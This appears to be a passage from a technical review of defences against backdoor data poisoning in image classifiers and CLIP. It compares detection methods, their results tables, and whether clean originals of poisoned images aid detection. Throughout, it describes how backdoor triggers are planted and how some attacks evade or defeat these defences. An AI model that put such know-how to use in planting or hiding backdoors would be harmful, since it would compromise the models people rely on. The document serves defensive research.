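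Width probably doesn't fully explain the poor results. Spectral signatures worked well on the ResNet that Tran and colleagues used to develop the method, which had 16 to 64 filters per layer and was about as narrow as the compact network. Tran and colleagues took the activations from the second-to-last residual unit because using that layer removed the most poisoned images on average, whereas Xiang and colleagues appear to have used the penultimate layer. This difference may account for some of the poor results.

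Comparing the methods by true positive rate alone can also mislead, because similar numbers of missed poisoned images can lead to very different attack success rates. On the wide network, activation clustering left 84 images with the cross in the training set, and the retrained network still had an attack success rate of 92.7%. Trigger estimation left 85 images with the four-pixel trigger, and the attack success rate fell to 3.5%.

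### Stronger triggers, other data and computing cost

The defence weakens as the trigger gets stronger. Xiang and colleagues varied the chessboard from 1 to 9 steps in attacks with three source classes:

| Chessboard strength (steps out of 255) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 95.8% | 97.2% | 89.0% | 82.5% | 71.3% |
| False positive rate | 3.1% | 8.4% | 7.7% | 12.2% | 2.4% |

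They detected all five attacks, but at 9 steps about 170 of the 600 poisoned images survived. They had expected trouble with large triggers, since the search looks for a small pattern. The stopping rule is one likely cause. A network that has learned a 9-step chessboard may also respond to a fainter one, so the search can stop early, and subtracting the result leaves a visible chessboard. Clean originals would then be of limited use, because the image still contains a working trigger after the subtraction.

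A more sophisticated attacker can train a substitute network and use it to compute a trigger that makes frogs more likely to be classified as "deer" even without poisoning. With 500 poisoned images carrying this trigger in the training set, the attack succeeded 92.2% of the time. The defence removed 96.4% of the poisoned images and 6.5% of the clean images labelled "deer", and the success rate after retraining was 6.7%. That is above the 4.9% maximum of the main experiments, but the trigger also worked 10.1% of the time on a network trained on clean data.

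The choice of network affected this defence less than the others. On MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, two other image network designs, its true positive rate ranged from 88.0% to 99.7% for the attacks with three source classes, compared with 1.0% to 95.8% for spectral signatures.

The supplement covers four more datasets, again with small images. After the defence ran with its default settings, no attack succeeded more than 1.0% of the time.

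| Dataset | Poisoned images | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,500 | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 900 | 95.4% | 5.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 360 | 99.7% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 600 | 93.5% | 5.2% |

In CIFAR-100, the 600 poisoned images outnumbered the 500 real images of the target class, so a method that assumes the smaller cluster is poisoned would have discarded the wrong images. These four results are hard to use as evidence about the clean originals because Xiang and colleagues describe deleting the originals only for CIFAR-10.

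The search took an average of 2,775 seconds per attack on the wide network, nearly as long as ordinary training (3,060 seconds). The number of class pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes would give 999,000 pairs, and at the same 31 seconds per pair the search would take almost a year on the same machine, without allowing for larger images.

Every trigger in these experiments is a fixed pattern, usually faint or very small, added to images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. The CIFAR-10 networks are convolutional designs published in 2018 or earlier. The results therefore provide little evidence about triggers that are objects covering part of a photograph, about full-sized photographs, or about newer kinds of network.

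### A later test with ten attacks and unequal classes

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against a wider range of attacks, citing the 2021 *Computers & Security* version. With classes of equal size, it had a true positive rate of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 10.3% against the chessboard attack, close to the original result. But activation clustering (97.8% and 2.8%) and spectral signatures (93.1% and 5.6%) both did better, so the 2020 ranking does not hold everywhere.

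The defence also worked moderately well on triggers it was not designed for. It found 78.5% of the images poisoned by warping and 80.1% of those with a trigger that differed from image to image. Its three lowest rates were 66.4% for the Sleeper Agent attack, 64.2% for SIG (which overlays a wavy pattern) and 14.3% for Narcissus.

Lin and colleagues list all three as clean-label attacks. If the poisoned images kept their correct labels in these runs, that would explain the low rates. Subtracting the trigger from a poisoned image of a truck leaves an image of a truck, so the network's answer should stay the same, and the defence keeps the image.

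Clean originals would then weaken this defence. The training set would contain the unmodified truck image with the label "truck", so the network would predict that label with even higher confidence after the subtraction. The argument that originals help this defence applies only to dirty-label attacks.

Lin and colleagues also made the classes unequal. They kept one class at full size, shrank the other nine, and had the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. The true positive rate for the chessboard fell quickly:

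| Size of the large class relative to each small one | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 92.1% | 73.9% | 41.6% | 13.6% | 16.4% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to unstable pattern estimates for the small classes, which also distort the statistical test. At a ratio of 200, a small class has only 25 images from which to estimate the trigger. Data augmentation might also explain part of the decline. Lin and colleagues' standard training includes random crops and flips, which Xiang and colleagues avoid when training the network for this defence. If Lin and colleagues used their standard training here too, the network may have learned the trigger less precisely.

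They also do not compare sets with and without the originals, although the earlier analysis would predict the largest effect in very small classes. A network trained on 25 cars and 5,000 trucks is likely to be much more confident about those cars than about a new one, which it may well mistake for a truck.

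## Experiments that compare each image with its neighbours

A car with a trigger still looks like a car, even when its label is "truck". The methods in the last section look for the backdoor in a network trained on the wrong labels. Other methods learn features from the images alone, so that similar images lie close together, then check whether each image's label agrees with its neighbours' labels. A clean original seems likely to matter here because it should be the closest match to its poisoned copy.

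### Features learned without labels

Wang and colleagues, whose linear argument appeared earlier, use SimCLR for this. SimCLR is a form of self-supervised learning, which means that the training signal comes from the images and not from labels. It takes a batch of K images and makes two altered views of each by cropping, flipping and recolouring it at random. A network turns each view i into a feature vector zᵢ, and training minimises the average of

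ℓ(i) = −log [ exp(zᵢ · z_α(i) / T) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / T) ]

Here α(i) is the other view of the same image, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The loss falls when two views of one image move closer together and when views of different images move apart. The temperature T controls how much the most similar views dominate the sum.

A small trigger should have little effect on features learned without labels. Cropping and recolouring during training often damage it, and nothing in the loss links it to the label "truck". In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) plotted the features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images in two networks. The poisoned images formed their own cluster in the network trained with labels, but lay among images of their true class in the SimCLR network.

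Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, measured how far an image's features moved when a small patch was added. They compared this distance with the distances between different images of the same class and between images of different classes, and concluded that the patch had a minimal effect.

Sabolić and colleagues found that two attacks moved the features of poisoned images away from every class: a clean-label attack with strong perturbations, and a strong attack with a logo as the trigger on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. In plots by Huang, Li and colleagues, however, the poisoned images from a clean-label attack stayed close to their true class. The two groups used different triggers and trained SimCLR for different lengths of time, which may explain the disagreement.

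### Filtering and relabelling

Wang and colleagues train a SimCLR network on the suspect images for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and then test every label with one of two rules.

The nearest-neighbour rule finds the k images whose features are most similar to those of the image being checked, and rejects that image if its label differs from the most common label among them. The experiments set k to half the size of a class, which is 2,500 for CIFAR-10, because smaller values made the filtering less accurate.

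The energy rule uses every image in the set. For image i and class c, it computes

S_c(i) = log of the average, over the other images k labelled c, of [ exp(zᵢ · z_k / T) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / T) ]

The denominator sums over all images except i, so it is the same for every class, and the comparison depends only on each class's average of exp(zᵢ · z_k / T). The rule rejects the image if the class with the highest average is not the one on its label.

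When 1,000 poisoned images carried a small patch, the energy rule left 2.9% of them in the training set and the nearest-neighbour rule left 3.2%. Each rule also rejected about 11% of the clean images, or more than 5,000. When Wang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, the nearest-neighbour rule rejected 78% of the clean images, and the retrained classifier was only 51% accurate.

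The nearest-neighbour rule left 3.2% of the poisoned images in the training set. These were the 32 images that kept the attack success rate at 68.9% in the earlier example. The second step of the method is meant to neutralise them. If the rule rejects an image with higher confidence than it has for 80% of the accepted images, the defender puts the image back under the predicted class. Most of these restored images are triggered cars now labelled "car", so the network learns that the trigger does not change the class. Adding relabelling to the filtering reduced attack success to 4.2%, while relabelling alone reduced it only to 79.8%.

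Sabolić and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different filter. After they removed suspicious images and retrained the network, it still assigned the target class to 95.9% of test images with a patch. Training it for two more epochs on relabelled images reduced this to 0.14%.

If the originals had been in these training sets, relabelling would have given the network the same car with and without the trigger, both labelled "car". That might weaken the backdoor further, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

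The experiments also included attackers who knew the defence and designed their triggers against it. This weakened the defence, especially when the triggers were large, but the model still assigned most triggered test images to classes other than the target.

### How much one original can change the result

The original's influence on the nearest-neighbour rule depends almost entirely on k. With k = 1, the rule predicts "car" for a poisoned car whose nearest neighbour is its original, and so rejects it. But the original's nearest neighbour is then probably the poisoned copy, so the rule rejects the original too. With 500 such pairs, it could reject every poisoned image along with 500 clean ones. A defender who relabelled each image to match its nearest neighbour would swap the two labels in each pair.

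With k = 2,500, the clean original has only one of the 2,500 votes, so it changes the outcome only when the leading classes are within about one vote of each other.

Restoring all the originals at once does little more. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 cars are poisoned and all the cars, triggered or not, are mixed evenly in one region of the feature space. Without the originals, about 2,250 of a poisoned car's 2,500 neighbours are labelled "car" and 250 are labelled "truck". With the originals, the split is about 2,273 to 227, so the rule rejects the image either way. The poisoned images that escape are probably cars that resemble trucks even without the trigger, and their originals would lie in the same ambiguous region.

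For the energy rule, the temperature matters more than the number of images. Suppose that a poisoned car has a similarity (zᵢ · z_k) of 0.95 to its original and 0.5 to each of 4,500 other cars. These figures are invented for the example. The original then counts for as much as exp(0.45 / T) ordinary cars:

| Temperature T | Ordinary cars the original is worth | Its share of the "car" total | Lead in similarity for trucks that it could overturn |
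|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.05% | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 2.0% | 0.002 |
| 0.07 | 619 | 12% | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 8,103 | 64% | 0.05 |

The last column assumes that the poisoned car is equally similar to every truck, and slightly more similar to trucks than to ordinary cars. At a temperature of 0.1, the clean original could correct a mistake only if the poisoned car's similarity to the trucks were below about 0.502. At 0.05, the original could outweigh all the other cars together.

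The table probably overstates the original's influence, because real similarities vary and a few close lookalikes would share that influence at low temperatures. Those lookalikes could also include other poisoned cars, which count towards "truck".

How much an original helps therefore depends on the detector. It can be decisive for a rule that relies on the closest match, but its effect is negligible for one that averages over thousands of images. A single original hardly matters in the version that Wang and colleagues found most accurate. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the labels of a whole cluster of SimCLR features to decide its class, so an original would again be one label among many. In that paper, the poisoned copies also replace the originals.

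### Whether training pushes the pair apart

The clean originals could also make detection harder. SimCLR treats an original and its poisoned copy as different images, and its loss pushes the representations of different images apart. The two differ only in the trigger, so when both are in a batch, the network can reduce its loss by representing the trigger more strongly. Poisoned images might then move away from their source class and towards each other, though this is an inference from the loss function.

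A poisoned image rarely shares a batch with its original. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned copies to CIFAR-10, the set has 50,500 images. With batches of 512, the size Huang, Li and colleagues used, the chance that a given pair shares a batch is 511 in 50,499, or about 1%, in each epoch. The pair would share a batch about ten times in 1,000 epochs, or once in 100. With the batches of 256 and 100 epochs that Sabolić and colleagues used, the average is about 0.5 times. Across all 500 pairs, though, batches of 512 bring about five pairs together in each epoch, and each of these trains the network to detect the same trigger.

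The effect of having an original and its poisoned copy in the same batch depends on the temperature, because the loss pushes hardest against the most similar views. With the similarities from the example above, about 50 other cars in the batch, and a similarity of zero for everything else, the original accounts for about 1% of the total push on its poisoned copy at a temperature of 0.5 and about 63% at 0.1. If the defender uses the same temperature for both SimCLR and the energy rule, the low temperatures that give an original more influence in the energy rule would also make SimCLR push the pair apart more strongly.

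A nearest-neighbour rule with a small k would fail on a tight cluster of poisoned images. With k = 20, all 20 neighbours of a poisoned car could be other poisoned cars labelled "truck", and the rule would accept the image. With k = 2,500 and 500 poisoned images, at most 499 of the neighbours could come from the cluster, so at least 2,001 would come from outside it. This may be one reason a large k worked better for Wang and colleagues.

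Their attack with a warping trigger used 5,000 poisoned images, enough to fill all 2,500 places. But the attack succeeded only 3.6% of the time after cleansing, so the poisoned images probably did not form a tight cluster. The clean originals were absent from this experiment too.

There is no direct evidence on this effect, because Wang and colleagues, Huang, Li and colleagues, Sabolić and colleagues and Pal and colleagues all replaced the originals with poisoned copies. The strong logo attack on ImageNet is indirect evidence that SimCLR can learn to represent a trigger even without an original paired with each poisoned copy. Any push from the originals would add to that. For CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the estimates suggest a weak effect at a temperature of 0.5 but do not rule out a noticeable one at 0.1.

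### Two other defences built on the same features

Huang, Li and colleagues proposed decoupled training (DBD), the main competing method to that of Wang and colleagues. It trains a SimCLR network without labels, freezes it, and trains only the final layers on all the labels. It then treats the half of the images with the lowest loss as credible and deletes the labels of the rest. Finally, it trains the whole network on both halves with semi-supervised learning, which can use the unlabelled images.

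On CIFAR-10, DBD kept the success rate of every attack in the paper below 2%. When Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the SimCLR network with one trained on labels, attack success rose above 98%.

An original would probably add little to DBD. Although it has nearly the same features as its poisoned copy, and by the linear margin argument it would be hard for the final layers to give the two different labels, the poisoned copy already conflicts with thousands of other car images. One more makes very little difference.

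Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the same CIFAR-10 attacks, with 5,000 poisoned images for the warping attack and 1,000 for the others. They supplied the target class to activation clustering and spectral signatures. The table gives attack success rates after each defence.

| Defence | Chessboard | Patch | Blended patch | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 67.6% |
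| Activation clustering | 100% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 68.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 97.4% | 3.2% | 49.9% | 63.5% |
| DBD | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| SimCLR, nearest-neighbour rule | 2.6% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| SimCLR, energy rule | 2.8% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

DBD has the lowest attack success in every column, although its lead over activation clustering on the blended patch is small. The two SimCLR rules and DBD all reduced the retrained networks' accuracy on clean test images, from 93% to 94% without a defence to between 91% and 93%.

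When Wang and colleagues increased the number of poisoned images in the chessboard attack, DBD failed, with attack success close to 100%. They suggest this happened because DBD chooses its credible images again after every epoch, so a few mistakes can let the network learn the trigger, after which more poisoned images look credible. Their own method filters only once, and it still worked with 10% of the training set poisoned. But Huang, Li and colleagues report that DBD prevented backdoors even at a poisoning rate of 20%, so its weakness probably depends on the trigger.

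Sabolić and colleagues replace the vote with a statistical model of each class. They train a normalizing flow, a network that estimates probability densities, on the SimCLR features of the images under each label. Each image from a suspected target class y then receives the score

s(z) = p_y(z) / (highest density of z under any other class)

A triggered car labelled "truck" should score low, because it fits the model for cars better than the model for trucks. For attacks that push images away from every class, the defence reverses the score. It relabels the most suspicious 15% of the target class, keeps the 30% that look cleanest (15% in the reversed case), and leaves the rest out of training.

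Across seven CIFAR-10 attacks, the average attack success rate was 0.48% and accuracy was 92.6%. One of the seven uses a blended trigger and is designed to hide poisoned images among clean ones in a network's features. It succeeded 99.97% of the time against DBD and 0.22% against the per-class models.

The method fails if it does not find the target class, as happened with only 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, where attack success stayed at 99.1%. To find the class, it checks whether the model for one label gives unusually high densities to images with other labels. Originals could help at this step, because the "truck" model has trained on their near-copies. But 50 originals would be about 0.1% of the 45,000 images with other labels, too few to change an average noticeably. With 5,000 poisoned images, the share would be 11%, but the method already works in that case without originals.

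### Features from a network the defender did not train

A defender can avoid training on the suspect images by using an existing network. Sabolić and colleagues tried this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Attack success with CLIP's features was between 0.1% and 0.9% for three attacks, about the same as with SimCLR. It reached 76.4% with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels.

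Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, isolated the effect of the features by keeping everything else fixed. Their attacker changes 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels and leaves every image as it was. For each image, they computed the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. They then measured how often a randomly chosen mislabelled image scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one, for an attack on dogs and cats:

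| Source of the features | Mislabelled image scores higher |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 54.6% |
| DINOv2, a public self-supervised network | 96.7% |
| Same design as the first, trained on clean labels | 99.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The last row is a control, since a defender with clean labels would not need to check them. It indicates that the problem in the first row comes from fitting the poisoned labels, not from training with labels in general.

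The attacker does not alter the images in this attack, so there are no separate originals. If a defender used the same check against triggered copies, the original would be one of a copy's 20 neighbours and account for 5 percentage points of its score. Dey and Islam delete an image when more than half of its neighbours disagree with its label, so the original would change the result only in borderline cases. The network never trains on the suspect set, so it cannot learn to separate a copy from its original.

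*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, instead of comparisons with neighbours, to check whether an image's content fits its label. It flags images whose labels match the output of a network trained on the suspect data but not the output of CLIP. A clean original in the training set doesn't affect CLIP's output, so it could only change what the suspect network learns.

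### Poisoned pairs of images and captions

CLIP itself needs a different kind of check because it trains on captions, which do not sort images into classes. Huang, Erfani and colleagues studied attacks on 2.3 million image-caption pairs from the web in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025). Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs (about 230), with a patch as the trigger and captions mentioning a banana, gave an attack success rate of 100%.

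CLIP's training pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the others in the batch. The poisoned images all share a trigger and similar captions, so they gather in a region far from ordinary images. Huang, Erfani and colleagues therefore look for isolated images. They train CLIP on the suspect data and compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. Their simplest score is the distance d(q) from image q to its 16th nearest neighbour. A second score compares this with the same distance for each of those neighbours:

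SLOF(q) = average, over the 16 neighbours o, of d(q) / d(o)

A value well above 1 means q lies in a much emptier region than its neighbours. The method works partly because poisoned images are rare. At a rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains on average 0.2 other poisoned images, so nearly all of a poisoned image's neighbours are clean and far from it.

With a ResNet-50 as the image network, a poisoned image had a higher SLOF than a clean one 97.1% to 99.96% of the time, depending on the attack. With a vision transformer, the range was 71.5% to 98.5%. The 71.5% figure came from a clean-label attack that succeeded only 19% of the time to begin with. Huang, Erfani and colleagues point out that a defender could cleanse the data with a ResNet-50 and then train any other network on the remaining images.

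They also removed the most suspicious 10% of pairs, using a refined version of SLOF, and retrained. Attack success fell below 1% for most triggers. For the patch, removing 1% was enough. Even removing 1% means discarding about 23,000 pairs to eliminate 230 poisoned ones, but accuracy hardly changed, probably because many of the discarded pairs were useless. For example, some of the images contained only a notice that the picture was no longer available.

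Huang, Erfani and colleagues describe the training set as a clean subset combined with a poisoned subset, a description that fits sets with or without the originals. Including the originals should make very little difference to this detector, because an original among the 2.3 million pairs has a less than 0.1% chance of appearing in the batch of 2,048 used for comparison. In training, with batches of 1,024 and 30 epochs, a poisoned image has about a 1.3% chance of ever being in the same batch as its original.

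If the clean original did appear in the comparison batch, it would tend to hide the poisoned image, because this detector flags isolated images and a close neighbour makes an image look less isolated. The effect would be small, since the score depends on the 16th neighbour. The original might also not be close to the poisoned image, because CLIP's training pulls the two towards different captions.

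Near-copies can also go unnoticed in a random batch when the dataset contains many more of them. When Huang, Erfani and colleagues examined the most isolated images in the unpoisoned data, they found similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These pictures occur 798 times in the data, but a batch of 2,048 contains only 0.7 of them on average, so each one can still look isolated. Models trained on such data had learned the cake as an accidental backdoor. A trigger recovered from a publicly released CLIP model changed that model's answer on 98.9% of test images.

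## Experiments in which the defender holds some trusted clean images

The defences in the last two sections used only the suspect data, apart from the few that also used a public network. Many others assume that the defender also has a trusted clean set. A defender learns different things from trusted images than from clean originals, though the two are easy to confuse because both are unaltered photographs.

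Thirty trusted images of trucks show how much ordinary trucks vary in colour, angle and background. An image of a car with the trigger added and the label "truck" may fall outside that range, but so may an image of an unusual real truck, and the defender cannot tell from the thirty images which details an attacker added. Comparing a poisoned image with its clean original isolates those details, but only for that image.

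Let h(x) be a network's activations for image x, and let z be a trusted image. Comparing the poisoned image x₀ + v\* with z gives

h(x₀ + v\*) − h(z) = [h(x₀ + v\*) − h(x₀)] + [h(x₀) − h(z)]

The first bracket is the effect of the trigger, which the defender could measure directly if it had the original. The second is the ordinary difference between two pictures. If x₀ is a car and z is a truck, it also includes the differences between cars and trucks. A defender with trusted images but no originals has to shrink the second bracket or work around it.

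### Reconstructing a clean version of each image

Yang and colleagues do both in SCR, which uses 30 trusted images per class. For images labelled "truck", it works as follows.

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the suspect data and record the activations h of each image in the last block of layers.
2. Find the mixture of the 30 trusted trucks that best reproduces h. The weights αⱼ are non-negative, add up to 1, and minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖², where the second term discourages reliance on a few trusted images.
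3. Subtract the mixture from h. What remains is the residual r.
4. Fit two Gaussian clouds of the same fixed spread to the residuals. One is centred on zero, for images that the trusted trucks explain well. The other is centred on a vector u, for images that all deviate in the same direction.
5. Repeat this for every label and compare the lengths of the vectors u. Flag a label if its length exceeds the median by more than ten times the typical deviation from the median.
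6. Under a flagged label, score each image by the component of r along u, and remove those above a threshold. To set the threshold, reconstruct each trusted truck from the other 29 and score it in the same way. With 30 trusted images, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean score.

Step 2 shrinks the second bracket by building a different z for every image. Step 4 relies on the trigger, which should move all the poisoned images in roughly the same direction, while the remaining differences between trucks point in many directions. Step 5 assumes the attacker has only one target class, which would stand out from the rest.

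Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors. The twelve attacks used patches, faint overlays, warping and triggers that differ from image to image, and four were clean-label attacks. Three attacks also included triggered images with correct labels, which make the poisoned images harder to separate. The table gives averages over the attacks on each dataset.

| Dataset | Attacks | True / false positive rate | Best average true positive rate among the other detectors | Attack success after retraining |
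|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.7% / 2.0% | 86.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.9% / 0.4% | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 9 | 99.8% / 0.2% | 87.0% | 0.1% |

Yang and colleagues ran each of the 30 combinations of attack and dataset ten times, and the lowest average true positive rate for any combination was 98.2%. When they removed the same number of images from each class at random, the average attack success rate stayed between 60% and 94%. SCR flagged no class in the three unpoisoned datasets.

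If the 2.0% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 covers all the clean images and SCR flagged only the target class, SCR discarded roughly a fifth of the real images in that class, even though the threshold should let through 99% of them. Yang and colleagues say a similar problem arose in another test because the method fits u to the suspect images, so even clean ones tend to score higher along u than the trusted images do. When they skipped step 5 and filtered every class, the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%.

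### Starting from a few verified images of both kinds

SAGE, by Han and colleagues, uses far fewer images. On CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified examples, of which 20 are clean (two per class) and two are poisoned.

The method first trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100, so the network used to judge the images has not been trained on any of the suspect data. Each training batch contains some images with known labels and others whose labels the network must predict from their similarity to the first group. The network therefore learns to place images of the same class close together.

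The defender then freezes the network and applies the same rule to poisoning. If gⱼ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a verified clean one, the score of image i is

ĝᵢ = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Both sums run over the 22 verified images, sim is the cosine similarity of two images' features, and the network learns τ during training. The defender removes the image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5.

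The method removes an image only if it is considerably more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones, because clean examples outnumber poisoned ones ten to one. If the image is equally similar to all 20 clean examples, the required difference in similarity is log(10)/τ. Han and colleagues report a τ of about 13 in one test of the extractor and 3.5 in another, which would make the required difference 0.18 or 0.65.

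They tested SAGE on four clean-label backdoor attacks, each poisoning 500 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the target class. Narcissus computes a trigger that strongly suggests the target class, and the three "Wicked" attacks choose which images to poison so that the model learns the trigger more easily. The table shows attack success rates after cleansing and retraining.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Confusion training |
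|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 9.9% |
| Wicked, patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 80.7% |
| Wicked, blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.8% |
| Wicked, wavy pattern | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1% |

SAGE weakened all four attacks and kept test accuracy between 92.8% and 94.9%, but a backdoor that works 46% of the time is still serious. Han and colleagues report how many poisoned images SAGE found for only one other kind of attack, which has no trigger and aims to change the model's answer for one chosen test image. Against that attack, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in total.

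When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of evenly across the classes, SAGE needed about five verified poisoned images to do as well as it had with two. It also discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

A verified poisoned image contains the trigger, so it gives the defender some of the information that an original would. But the trigger is mixed with the rest of the picture, and somebody has to find the first two poisoned images. That may be difficult, given how many clean-label images the professional annotators missed in the study described earlier.

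### Two earlier methods that retrain the network

In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) use trusted images to make a network forget what ordinary objects look like. Their method, confusion training, takes a network trained on the suspect data and continues training it on batches of suspect images mixed with trusted images that carry random wrong labels. The trusted images count 19 times as much as the suspect ones, and their labels change at every step so that the network cannot memorise them. The network stops recognising ordinary trucks, but the trusted images do not break the link between the trigger and "truck". The defender therefore removes images whose labels the network still predicts.

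With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training found at least 96.0% of the poisoned images in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. With 250, it found at least 84.3%, with a false positive rate of at most 21.4%. Its results were less consistent in the later SCR experiments, where it had 300 trusted images and found none of the poisoned images in two of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks.

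*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a detector with two opposing goals. One step pushes its outputs for trusted images towards equal values for all classes, and the next pushes those for suspect images away from equal values. The two steps roughly cancel for clean images, because these resemble the trusted ones, but not for poisoned images. An inner loop first picks out the most suspicious images in each batch, so the second step acts mainly on those.

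ASSET used 1,000 trusted images without labels and found between 90.7% and 100% of the poisoned images in each of seven CIFAR-10 attacks. One was a Narcissus attack with only 25 poisoned images. ASSET found 23 of them, while confusion training found none. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 9.7% of the time.

Both methods can fail when the defender trains only part of a network. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a network trained on other images and trained only its final classification layers on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. With 1,000 clean images, confusion training found none of the poisoned images, while ASSET found 32% of those with a patch and 23% of those with a blended trigger. The researchers attribute confusion training's failure to the large share of clean images that still fit their labels afterward. This is plausible, because training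 on random labels cannot change what the frozen layers compute.

Pan and colleagues had obtained much better results for ASSET when training only the last layer. Against a blended trigger, ASSET reached 99.2% and confusion training 0%. ASSET's detector is a separate network that the defender trains in full. Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender lacks the computing power for this, which may explain much of the difference.

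### Whether the trusted images could include originals

In an experiment, the researcher creates both the poisoned set and the trusted set, often from the same benchmark. If the researcher takes the trusted images from the clean training set before the attack, some of them may be originals of poisoned images. The defender would then hold originals that a real attacker poisoning their own images would never have supplied.

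The expected overlap is the number of trusted images multiplied by the share of the training set that the attacker altered. For 1,000 trusted images drawn at random from 50,000, of which 500 are later poisoned, it is

1,000 × 500 / 50,000 = 10

The chance of no overlap is about 1 in 25,000. Ten originals cover only 2% of the poisoned images, but a method that looked for matching pairs could recover the trigger from those ten and use it to find the other 490. If the researcher instead reused the 500 deleted originals as the trusted set, it would contain the original of every poisoned image.

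None of the papers on these four methods shows any overlap, and three of them rule it out.

| Method | Trusted images for CIFAR-10 | Where they came from | Could they include originals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 2,000 | Test images | No |
| ASSET | 1,000 | Test images | No |
| SAGE | 20 clean, 2 poisoned | The poisoned training set | No, because poisoned images had replaced the originals |
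| SCR | 300 | Not specified in the paper's main text | Only if the researchers drew them from the training set before poisoning it |

Even in that case, the SCR results would probably change very little. In a dirty-label attack, the original is a trusted "car" and the poisoned copy is labelled "truck". SCR reconstructs images labelled "truck" only from trusted trucks, so it would never compare the poisoned copy with its original. In a clean-label attack, the original would be among the trusted images used for the reconstruction, which could rely on it almost entirely. The residual would then be close to the effect of the trigger alone.

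But if a tenth of the target class in CIFAR-10 is poisoned, only about three of the class's 30 trusted images would be originals of poisoned images, and they would help find only about three of the 500 poisoned images. SCR found at least 99.96% of the poisoned images in every clean-label attack, so it must have found nearly all of those whose originals were not in the trusted set.

An overlap would make SAGE less effective, because an original among the verified clean examples would lower the score of its poisoned copy. Suppose the copy has a similarity of 0.98 to its original and 0.90 to each of the two verified poisoned images. With τ = 13, the original alone would outweigh both poisoned images and hold the copy's score below 0.42, so SAGE would keep the copy.

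It is harder to predict whether originals in the trusted set would help or hurt confusion training and ASSET. An original there would push the network to treat two nearly identical pictures differently, which should make it rely more on the trigger. But if the trigger is very faint, what the network learns about the original might carry over to the poisoned copy and hide it.

### How far a trusted set makes up for missing originals

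For detection on these benchmarks, a trusted set can largely make up for the missing originals. Qi and colleagues altered images in place and took their trusted images from the test set, so their defender had no originals. Confusion training still found at least 96% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10.

A test of ASSET with trusted images from other datasets supports this. Against a patch attack on CIFAR-10, the true positive rate was 99.5% with CIFAR-10 test images, 98.6% with images from CIFAR-100 and 87.3% with images from STL-10, another collection of everyday objects and animals. With traffic signs as the trusted images, ASSET removed every clean image and no poisoned ones. The trusted images evidently have to resemble the training data in general but do not have to match particular poisoned images.

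The trusted images also have to be clean. One poisoned image among the 1,000 lowered ASSET's true positive rate to 85.4%, and ten lowered it to 0.2%.

A single trusted image cannot replace an original, however. When Yang and colleagues replaced the mixture in SCR with the one trusted image most similar to each suspect image, the true positive rate fell to 18.1% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two datasets. Even the closest of 30 trusted truck images differs from the suspect image in many ways, and those differences can obscure the trigger. Averaging the five closest images gave a rate of 80.1% on CIFAR-10, and the tailored mixture did better still.

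These methods therefore make up for missing originals by combining many images. SCR needs enough poisoned images to reveal a common direction, and SAGE needs the unverified images to resemble the two known ones. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat, but they did not test this. Even then, comparing a single poisoned image with its clean original would expose the trigger, at least for that image.

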